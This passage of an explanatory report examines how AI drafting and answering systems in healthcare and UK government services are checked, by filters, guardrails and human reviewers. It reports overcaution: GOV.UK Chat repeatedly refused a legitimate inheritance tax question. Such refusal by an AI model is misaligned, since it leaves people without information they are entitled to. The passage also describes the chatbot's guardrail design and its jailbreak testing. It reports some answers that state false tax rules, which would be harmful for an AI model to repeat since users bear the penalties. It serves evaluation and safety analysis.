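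The second arrangement finds seven more hazards than the first, but the clinician has to read 149 more messages, about 21 for each extra hazard. Reading the last 122 messages would find the remaining five hazards, at about 24 messages each, so a clinic with time for the second arrangement might as well read everything. The researchers did not measure reading time, but at an assumed minute per message, the second arrangement would save about two of the nearly seventeen hours needed to read everything.

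Results in a clinic could well be worse. The researchers found the 0.855 setting by trying every threshold on the test messages, which tends to overstate a tool's performance. The calculation also assumes that the clinician recognises every hazard in the queue, but someone who has just read nine false alarms may skim the tenth message.

The network is also unusual because its patients visited emergency departments about four times a year, roughly four times the national rate for adults on Medicaid. If only 2% of messages were hazardous, the same filter would raise about 42 alerts for each real hazard.

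The tools look more useful for deciding what to read first. Of the messages that at most one tool flagged, 4% were hazardous. The share rose to 6% with two or three flags, 13% with four to six, and 25% with seven or more. The quarter of messages with at least four flags contained 79 of the 165 hazards. A clinician who read these first and then the rest would reach many hazards sooner, without the filter hiding any. The published workflow automatically escalates messages with seven or more flags, although three in four of them are harmless.

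A large medical group in southern California already uses software to help staff find urgent messages first, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*. Its designers chose to accept more false alarms for urgent messages. In a study of more than three million messages, the time to answer urgent ones fell from 22 hours to 5. The group also set up a central team of clinicians to handle messages, so the software may not account for the whole drop. The software sorted messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 44% for patients' own ratings of urgency, but accuracy does not measure how many urgent messages it missed.

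Basu and colleagues did not measure how many hazards ordinary staff would miss without any filter, so it is unknown whether 12 per 1,000 is an improvement. People who sort messages also have biases. Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages* (2026) reports an analysis of 3.6 million messages in which greetings, length and punctuation affected whether patients heard back from their own physician. Black patients were 11.6% less likely to hear back from their own physician, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

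### When a perfect guardrail can exist

Filters will improve, but could a filter on a model's output ever be perfect? *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden text and no others. The paper proves that if the language model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the policy forbids a given text.

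An algorithm that decides whether the policy forbids a text is itself a perfect guard, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular text. They can run the model on every prompt, with every possible outcome of its random choices, until it produces that text, which it eventually will because it can produce any text. They then check whether the guard blocks it. This procedure always ends with the right answer, so the policy is decidable.

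If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could list them and reverse its verdict on each. The corrected guard would then decide the policy, which is impossible.

A ban on certain phrases is decidable, because a simple program can search for them. A policy that forbids all and only false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, and so is one that forbids exactly the programs that would do harm when run. Harmful medical advice is a less clear case. Amer and colleagues prove that a policy on what a message leads its reader to do is undecidable, but their proof applies only to an imaginary reader who, unlike a patient, carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

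The theorem is about the number of errors among all possible texts and does not give a minimum error rate in use. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts that a model will almost never write and right about nearly all the others. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes, although no single method can build such guards for every case. Real models also stop at a maximum length, so their possible outputs are finite in number and a perfect guard exists in principle, for example an enormous table that lists the verdict for each output.

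The theorem therefore does not explain why the hand-written rules caught only 10 of 165 hazards. Those rules screened incoming messages, and a better filter could catch many more without contradicting the theorem. A low average error rate also does not protect against someone who looks for texts that a guard gets wrong.

Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for any rule about what a text means or causes, set for a particular kind of use and attacker. They also want organisations to name people to review mistakes, and to give them enough information, time and authority to overrule the system.

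## Human review on its own: doctors checking AI-drafted replies

Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients usually rely on a clinician to catch its mistakes. A patient sends a question through a portal, a secure website linked to the medical record. A language model drafts a reply, which a doctor or nurse must approve before the patient sees it. More than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

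### What the clinician sees

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe a drafting system that 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital used for 16 weeks in 2024. Software first sorted each message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. The system then combined that category's standing instructions with the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, current medicines and future appointments. GPT-4 then wrote a draft.

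Clinicians saw the patient's message and the draft, and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. The system had no button for sending the draft straight to the patient. Clinicians had no access to the model's instructions, so they probably couldn't tell which parts of the chart it had received.

In one exchange, a patient recovering from norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and suggested waiting that long. The clinician noticed that the sample was for a calprotectin test, which measures gut inflammation, and advised waiting four weeks. The clinician's reply also explained what would happen if the result was high. The draft was reasonable enough that someone in a hurry could have sent it.

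### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested this safeguard in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third left out urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug.

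In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed a child's ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% left each error in, so at least one doctor in five edited the draft but missed the error. An edit therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the content. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

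The study was small, and the doctors may have taken less care than they would with real patients. All of them worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies.

### Randomised trials of wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

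Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points. Because the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, part of the gap may come from correct advice raising the first group's scores.

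Other research suggests that wrong AI advice makes clinicians less accurate, and that experience only partly protects them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy below its baseline. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

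In one randomised trial with real patients, however, doctors evidently didn't copy a chatbot's output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. But this comparison tests for a general pattern, so it could easily miss a doctor who followed one bad suggestion.

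### Editing and time in real clinics

Clinicians answering real messages reject many more drafts than the simulation would suggest. In the Dutch hospital, they started from the draft in 58% of replies but kept more than a tenth of its wording in only about a quarter of all replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites another live pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

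Drafts save little or no time. Dutch clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who wrote from scratch. But they spent 53 seconds reading before they began, compared with 34. The median total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without it, which is no real difference. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, but turnaround still improved by about 7%. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a longer pilot in which support staff saved 23 seconds per reply and clinicians saved three.

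Drafts may still be worth having. Wang and Wang also cite a five-week pilot in which clinicians felt less burdened and exhausted, even though they spent as long reading and writing as before.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) examines why clinicians delete so much of a draft by comparing drafts from three small language models with replies that clinicians wrote without the usual time pressure. Without special training or examples, the models' drafts contained about 26% of what the clinicians wrote, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". The models in the study were particularly weak at asking patients for more information.

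The university's announcement adds that editing AI drafts may take doctors longer than writing the replies themselves. That is an inference from the text, since the overlap scores do not measure time. The scores also count any sentence the clinician did not write as one to delete, though some may be harmless or even useful.

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, timed nine eye doctors in India as they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft from GPT-4o, or telling the model what to change. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

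| | Writing | Editing | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 s | 28 s | 46 s |
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time when changed | – | 50 s | 85 s |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

On average, doctors handled AI drafts almost twice as fast as they wrote answers, and nearly all of the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. A draft they changed took 50 seconds, about as long as writing an answer. Based on these figures, they would have approved an unchanged draft in about 21 seconds on average. In that time, a doctor could read about 60 words but could hardly look anything up.

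Even so, the doctors produced fewer harmful answers with drafts than without them, and their colleagues rated the draft-assisted answers as more accurate and more complete. For common questions about a routine operation, quickly reviewing a draft worked better than writing an answer from scratch in a hurry. The questions came without a patient's history, so the test provides little evidence about messages like the one from the child's parent.

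The field figures on editing don't show how many errors got through. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take their adoption figures as a sign of safe use, but the outcomes they measured were use, wording and time. Wang and Wang point out that a low editing rate can mean the drafts are good, the review is superficial or reviewers trust the system too much.

### Why errors get past a qualified reader

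Part of the explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea one sees. One of the Indian eye doctors would normally tell patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but he let a draft that said one week stand because it was "not completely wrong". A doctor writing from scratch has to decide what is going on, while a doctor checking a draft only has to decide whether the reply is acceptable. A reply about stomach bugs can pass that check because it suits many messages about a vomiting child.

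Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is nothing on the page to correct, according to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes. The paper also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. Checking a transcript is probably easier, because it can be compared with what someone said, while a doctor who reviews a reply about the vomiting child has to think of the missing diagnosis.

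Attention also falls when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most drafts were fine, even though more than one in five contained an error. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers might miss a larger share of them. Patients could still be safer overall, but review would contribute less to their safety.

Time pressure makes these problems worse. According to the Dutch researchers, clinicians deal with up to 20 messages and spend 50 minutes in the inbox each day, more than a third of it outside working hours. On a day with 20 messages, that leaves two and a half minutes for each. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check. An AI-drafted reply is hard to check when the doctor has to open the chart, find the last blood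 test and look up the current vaccination schedule, yet the doctor is still responsible for it.

Many people also suspect that fluent, confident prose makes readers less careful. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the studies it identified had not tested it directly.

### When a kind reply is wrong

Language models are good at sounding kind. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and pooled the empathy ratings from four of them. AI replies scored higher than physicians' by a standardised mean difference of 1.02, a gap of about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average AI reply would have scored above about 85% of the physicians' replies.

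The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.60, and results varied considerably across the four studies. In one, on inflammatory bowel disease, specialists and ChatGPT scored almost the same. The studies used older models, and none of the four tested drafts that a clinician had edited. Length may also explain some of the effect. In another study in the review, the AI's answers averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians'.

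A kind reply can do harm, as in this invented example. A parent writes that her daughter has been vomiting since last night, is very thirsty and is breathing fast. The draft says: "I'm so sorry Maya is feeling poorly. Stomach bugs are miserable, and you're doing a great job looking after her. Offer small sips of water, and let us know if she isn't better in two days." This would be a good reply if Maya had a stomach bug, but thirst and fast breathing can be signs of ketoacidosis. She needs emergency care, and the reassurance makes her parent more likely to wait.

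Patients cannot be expected to notice such a mistake. Richter and colleagues describe a German study in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 medical questions. Physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but the patients could not identify these and rated them highly. Patients' approval therefore cannot replace a check of the content, although ChatGPT gave fewer harmful answers than the human experts did.

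Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) write in *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on the review, that the effects on trust and safety are still unknown. No study in the review measured trust directly or was a randomised trial. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if the clinician has the knowledge, time, tools and incentive to catch what the patient cannot. Otherwise, they warn, clinicians will approve replies without properly checking them.

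### What helps reviewers

A compulsory click achieves little, as critics say, but hospitals can change what reviewers see and how much they have to read. The best evidence so far is for warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 doctors with AI training, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

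Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the scores. These doctors did 7.6 percentage points better than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial does not show which part of the display helped, and a green light on a wrong answer could well do harm. The lights are an automatic check whose result goes to the reviewer, so the trial is evidence for combining human review with a guardrail.

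The evidence for highlighting is weaker. In the Indian study, doctors who told the model how to revise a draft saw its additions in green and its deletions in red, and their answers were rated slightly less harmful than those edited by hand. But highlighting wasn't the only difference between the two methods, and instructing the model took longer. The highlights also marked what the model had just changed, and nobody has shown that they would draw attention to an error in the original draft.

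Showing the model's reasoning does not seem to be enough. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer often stuck with their first diagnosis or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. Showing a source is more promising, because the doctor can check a vaccination date against the official schedule without having to trust the model's explanation of its reasoning. The finding that people defer more when checking is difficult also supports this, but only indirectly. A source would also help little in the case of the vomiting child unless the screen made the symptoms prominent. Google's research system g-AMIE has a review screen that shows the patient's history alongside the proposed message.

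A hospital could plant errors in some drafts to measure how many its reviewers miss, and this might also keep reviewers alert. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. There seems to be no published trial of this with patient messages, and the software would have to stop the faulty test drafts from reaching patients. Wang and Wang recommend the more modest step of auditing a random sample of replies and a further sample of the riskiest. Corrections from such audits are more useful if they are also added to the knowledge base, as corrections are in CataractBot, an assistant for eye patients in India.

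Finally, hospitals could give reviewers fewer drafts to read and more time for each. The New York system could have started by not drafting replies to messages that didn't need one. Sending doctors only the riskier cases is harder because it requires a filter that can recognise them, and no one seems to have tested this approach in a trial either. The best arrangements that Basu and colleagues tested on patients' messages still sent clinicians more than 700 of every 1,000.

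## Retrieval and guardrails with review after the fact: GOV.UK Chat

Some services receive too many questions for anyone to read each reply before it goes out. A few British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, according to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the UK government's May 2026 launch announcement for GOV.UK Chat. GOV.UK Chat is an assistant in the government's mobile app that uses the guidance on GOV.UK to answer questions. No official reads an answer before the user does. The system applies retrieval and guardrails before it releases an answer. Staff review flagged conversations afterwards, so any checking before then is up to the user.

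### From official pages to a draft

The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, built the assistant on Anthropic's Claude models. The assistant searches only about 80,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages. According to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record of the version piloted in October 2025, a filter removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that don't suit a chatbot. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the new version goes to the search index.

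Staff also reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and designed weights that move current and relevant pages up the ranking, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The weights should help with pages like the HM Treasury announcement that could have misled the carer in Leeds, but they cannot help when the guidance itself is wrong, as the guidance on carers' fluctuating earnings was for ten years. The team warned departments in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that the assistant can only be as good as what they publish.

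The selection leaves out the detailed manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. The assistant may therefore not suit complex tax queries, according to *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

The system then splits each page at its headings. In October 2025 this turned about 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 passages. Each passage keeps a description of its page and the headings above it, so a paragraph on pension contributions reaches the model with a label showing which benefit it belongs to. The search still has to find both that paragraph and the one with the earnings limit.

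The search matches passages to questions by meaning. A separate model converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adjusts their order using the weights. Someone who types "heating payment" can therefore find a page about the Winter Fuel Payment. The team has also experimented with adding a keyword search, like the one in Tlaxcala, and is still working on this part.

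Some messages don't need a search, so a router, which is another call to the language model, picks a response strategy for each message from a fixed list. It can return a greeting, ask the user to clarify, turn away a request for advice or pass a genuine question on for an answer. Because the router infers what the user wants from the wording, two people who need the same information may get different treatment.

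The model is instructed to answer genuine questions using only the supplied passages and to cite the ones it relies on. Passages and answers use a fixed data format, which helps prevent invented links. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, the assistant gives a partial answer and points to the nearest relevant guidance. The team prefers an incomplete answer with its limits made clear, or no answer, to a misleading one.

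### Guardrails before and after the draft

Fixed code checks each incoming question for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and shows the user the reason. Salaries are allowed through, and many questions about tax and benefits depend on them. A language model then checks whether the message is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into a response outside its purpose.

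After the model writes a draft, another call to a language model compares it with a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any the draft breaks, for example "3, 4". The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a guide for developers, says the rules exclude things such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The official record also lists tone, quality and advice in general. The user sees nothing until the whole draft has passed.

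The developers considered checking each rule with a separate call to the model. That would have made it easier to see why a draft failed, but it would have been slower and more expensive. According to the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), they chose a single combined check, though they acknowledged that its long instructions might make it less reliable. They also planned to watch for false alarms, which would stop users from getting acceptable answers.

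The full list of rules is private, but none of the published examples checks the facts in a draft against the passages it is based on. The team measures groundedness when it evaluates new versions, but that evaluation does not block individual ungrounded answers before they reach users. For example, a reply with the wrong tax threshold would not break the rules about politics or privacy.

The guardrails have done well against deliberate misuse. All 508 jailbreak attempts that users made during the pilots failed, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Even if future attempts were of the same kind, this result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6%. Attackers also learn, so future attempts may be different. The government's AI Security Institute, which tested the assistant, found it resilient overall but pointed out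 that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail.

After GOV.UK Chat sends an answer, automated monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. Staff can read the stored conversations for up to 12 months. Their review can improve later answers, but it comes too late for a user who has already acted. The app keeps a user's conversations for 90 days, so the team could post a correction there, although its published descriptions mention no such feature. In the official record of the pilot, the entry for "human review" lists only the user, who can open the linked pages and check the answer.

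### The pilots and the 90% figure

The team ran two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The team credits both its own work and better language models, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers. The automated tools use a language model to compare each answer with an ideal one and measure factual precision (roughly the share of the answer's statements that are right) and factual recall (the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes). Human assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers rated inaccurate addressed only part of the question. This standard is stricter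 than that of the Stanford test of legal tools, which counted a true answer to half the question as correct.

The assistant answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the answers it gives, about 792 of every 1,000 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 88 get an answer with something wrong or missing, and 120 get none. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that users asked more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks between a quiet release on 26 March 2026 and the official launch, and that performance matched the pilot's. If only half of those questions were in scope, the same rates imply about 660 flawed answers.

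There is less evidence on how well the assistant served its users. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found it useful and 64% were satisfied, but the team analysed only 45 responses, so these figures probably represent 33 and 29 people. Research on the web version found the assistant faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, and comparable to the site's search box. The team also scores interaction quality in its manual evaluations, but its headline results don't include a figure for it.

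### Asking back, setting expectations and making people wait

Several design choices affect both information quality and interaction quality. In the web pilot, some people phrased questions in ways the assistant couldn't answer with confidence, and they received no answer. The team then let the assistant ask clarifying questions. Asking the carer which benefit "this benefit" refers to would give the search the benefit's name. The team attributes the 88% answer rate to this change but gives no earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

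Clarifying questions work only if the assistant keeps the conversation history, but that history can also cause errors. The Government Digital Service's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises people to clear their chat before starting a new subject, because this makes answers more accurate. A carer who moves from Universal Credit to Carer's Allowance in one conversation may not think to clear the chat first.

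Before users ask their first question, three screens tell them what the assistant is for, that AI can make mistakes so they should check the sources, and how the government uses their conversations. The second message is there because, in earlier research, some people thought answers could not be wrong if they came from GOV.UK. Others thought only their own badly worded questions could cause errors, or that they would notice any mistake. A short warning on the start page had not been enough, so the team tried a series of timed messages and asked users to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

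After that change, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could contain inaccurate information, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). People who understand a warning may still not act on it. The figure comes from an older web version, which had longer explanations than the app.

Links under every answer make checking easier, but the team found that users also treated the list of sources as a sign of credibility. As with the legal research tools, people can trust an answer more because it has links, even if they never open them.

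An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. The team asked 144 people to try four speeds and three ways of displaying a response, and satisfaction rose when answers came faster. People also liked streaming, in which the first words appear while the model is still generating the rest. The team is considering streaming, but says this would require redesigning some of the guardrails first.

The output check reads a finished answer, but streaming shows people the answer while it is still being written. Checking only the opening, as in *DCD*, could miss problems later in the answer. Checking every sentence separately would mean eight calls to a model for an eight-sentence answer, which would bring back the cost and delay that the developers avoided in 2024. The app could delete an answer that fails halfway through, but the user may already have read the bad part. And no check can tell that a reply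 lacks a vital condition until the reply is complete. For example, a carer might read "Yes, you can work and claim" and put the phone away before the earnings limit appears several seconds later.

The search finishes before the writing starts, so the app could show links to the official pages while users wait for the answer to be drafted and checked. People who only wanted the right page could go straight to it, though some of the links might be irrelevant.

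### What outside testers found

Critics tested the assistant as soon as it launched. Dan Neidle, a tax expert who founded Tax Policy Associates, put questions to it for The Times, and LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reported two of his questions. The consumer organisation Which? tried questions that its readers often ask. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) published its own tests in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

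| Tester | Question, in short | Response | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neidle | Does a £1,000 rise from £99,000 affect tax-free childcare? | No, the scheme has no upper income limit | There is a limit of £100,000 |
| Neidle | Do I owe tax on two MacBooks sold for £1,300? | It depends whether the profit is subject to capital gains tax | A MacBook isn't subject to that tax |
| LITRG | Is capital gains tax due if I give my sister a house? | No | The law generally treats the gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due |
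| LITRG | My pension is £33,000. Must I repay my heating payment? | No, with a later suggestion to check the threshold | The £35,000 threshold applies to all taxable income |
| Which? | How is rent taxed? | Correct allowances and deadlines | Three important rules missing |
| Which? | How can I reduce inheritance tax? | Repeated refusals | No useful information |

The childcare answer denied that there was an income limit, rather than just omitting it. On Neidle's figures the parent might still qualify, because the rise takes their income to exactly £100,000 and the cut-off applies only above that. But a parent who believed the explanation could accept a slightly larger rise and lose all the support, as can happen with Carer's Allowance.

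A strict groundedness check could have caught this, because a passage that doesn't mention a limit is not evidence that there is no limit. But the check might still have passed the answer if the search had returned a page about another childcare scheme that has no limit. Monitoring would probably not have flagged the conversation unless it compared facts with sources, because nothing in the reply looks unsafe.

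The team says it cannot patch individual questions because the assistant covers tens of thousands of pages, so every fix has to work across the whole site. A check for sudden cut-offs could do that. Whenever a user mentions a figure close to a threshold on a relevant page, the system could require the answer to state the threshold and what happens on the other side of it. This one rule would cover childcare, Carer's Allowance and the winter fuel charge, provided the search found the right page.

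The winter fuel answer needed a different fix because the missing fact was about the person. If the pension was their only income, "no" was correct, and a groundedness check might well have passed it. Only a question such as "Do you have any other taxable income?" could have supplied the missing fact. The assistant asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but the user's question was clear. LITRG's main worry was that people would read the first line and stop. Putting the condition before the conclusion would reduce that risk even without a clarifying question.

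With the MacBooks, the assistant gave a general rule about capital gains without working out whether it applied to laptops. Neidle called the answer "stupid". A reviewer with some knowledge of tax would probably have removed the reference to capital gains and asked whether the seller was running a business or selling their own old computers. An automatic check is less likely to flag the answer, because the general rule is real and the answer is only "it depends".

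The logs would show whether the answer about the house was wrong because the search didn't retrieve the rule on gifts or because the model didn't use it. A tax adviser would have recognised the mistake without any logs, but no adviser checks the assistant's answers before users see them.

The answer about rent gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits of £2,500 and £10,000, and the registration deadline of 5 October. It left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and their actual expenses, that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense, and that new digital reporting rules apply to those earning more than £50,000. When the tester from Which? asked about the digital rules directly, the assistant explained them in detail. The knowledge base therefore contained these rules, so curation did not cause their omission. Either the search did not retrieve them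 for a general question about rent, or the model left them out.

This answer also shows why the team measures recall as well as precision. It had five correct facts, counting the tax on rent itself, and no false ones, so its precision was 100%. If a complete answer needed those five and the three that Which? found missing, its recall was 5/8, or about 63%. It would still have passed a groundedness check. Someone has to decide which facts are necessary, and a person with one lodger may not want all eight.

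In the inheritance tax test, the controls caused the failure. The assistant first replied that it could not give advice or could not answer, apparently because of the router. On the third attempt it said that its response did not meet the content guidelines, so the output guardrail had presumably blocked a draft. The tester rephrased the question as the message suggested and was refused again. A partial answer could have listed the exemptions that GOV.UK describes and left the planning to a professional.

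None of these tests gives an error rate, because the testers asked few questions and some were probably looking for weak points. LITRG also found good answers, including a full and useful one on whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. Its impression was that accuracy on tax was below 90%, which could be true even if the government's average is correct, because accuracy on one topic can be lower than the average across all topics. Tax is also one of the subjects users ask about most.

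### Information or advice

The government responds to such criticism by saying that the assistant offers information, not advice. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app terms and conditions* tell users to get professional or specialist advice before acting on the content. Neidle objects that the assistant "gives the impression it provides advice". Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, defended the assistant's accuracy, calling it "much more accurate than the human context". LBC's report includes no figures for that comparison.

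The government's publicity supports Neidle's point. The launch announcement promised "clear and reliable answers", and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in it that people shouldn't have to search hundreds of pages "to get a straight answer". The announcement's sample questions include "What free childcare am I entitled to?" and "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" Someone who asks the second question wants to know about her own case. If the reply sounds like a decision on it, a line in the terms and conditions is unlikely to change how she reads the reply.

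Links don't fully solve the problem either. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* argues that the clearer and more personal an answer is, the more reasonable it is to assume that someone or something has already done the interpretation. Unlike a search engine, which leaves the reader to apply the rule, the assistant has chosen the passages and applied them before she sees the links.

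The government has a good reason to answer personal questions. People rarely ask for the general rules, and an assistant that refused every question containing "I" would be nearly useless. The inheritance tax refusals are an example of the system being too cautious. Controlling the form of the answer may therefore help more than sorting questions into requests for information and requests for advice.

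In the winter fuel example, the reply "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" states a conclusion about the person. An alternative would be "You keep the payment if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less. Your pension is below that. Do you have any other income?" Both replies use the same guidance and address the user's situation, but the second makes the missing condition hard to overlook and lets the user supply it easily. The router currently screens questions, and in these few tests it let through a risky request for a verdict on childcare while blocking a request for general facts about inheritance tax.

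The difference matters to users because they bear the consequences of a wrong answer. Which? warns that someone who acts on one must still pay any tax due and could face a penalty, and that blaming the assistant is unlikely to help, given the repeated reminders to check its answers.

### Handing over to staff

Some people in the pilots wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the assistant couldn't offer. In December 2025 the team said it was exploring the idea of a handover to departments' support staff, and in March 2026 it described this as a longer-term aim. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published on 19 August, did not announce one. The next improvement it describes is help for people who don't know how to ask their first question.

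Some people want help from a person. In comments on the team's blog post about its plans, readers asked for help with changing a phone number, cancelling a visa application and getting into a tax account, and staff replied with links to the right contact pages. In September 2026 the charity Citizens Advice called for a "right to talk to a human" at essential services such as banks and energy companies, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot*. Almost half of the people who had to use a chatbot found it unhelpful. That research did not cover GOV.UK Chat, and the government says its helplines will stay open.

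A full handover would be hard to build. The assistant has no access to what people have told other government services, and its input filter rejects the phone numbers and email addresses that an adviser might need to call someone back. Departments would also need enough staff to take the conversations. A smaller step would be to include the right helpline in every refusal, and a sentence the user could read out to explain what they had already asked. The router is supposed to offer a constructive way forward when it rejects a question, but the Which? tester who asked about inheritance tax was told only to rephrase.

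## A person checks every answer: CataractBot and Caddy

Unlike GOV.UK Chat, two smaller services have a person check every answer, though at different stages. CataractBot, at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, replies to patients within seconds, labels the reply as unverified, and later sends a doctor's confirmation or correction. Caddy drafts answers for advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of British charities that gives free advice on benefits, debt and housing. Advisers see a draft only after a supervisor has approved it.

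The hospital considered holding its answers back too. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hospital's doctors see about 50 patients and perform about ten cataract operations a day, so they may not look at their phones for hours. Staff expected that patients waiting for an answer would keep phoning the hospital or search the web, so they chose to answer at once.

### From a patient's question to the knowledge base

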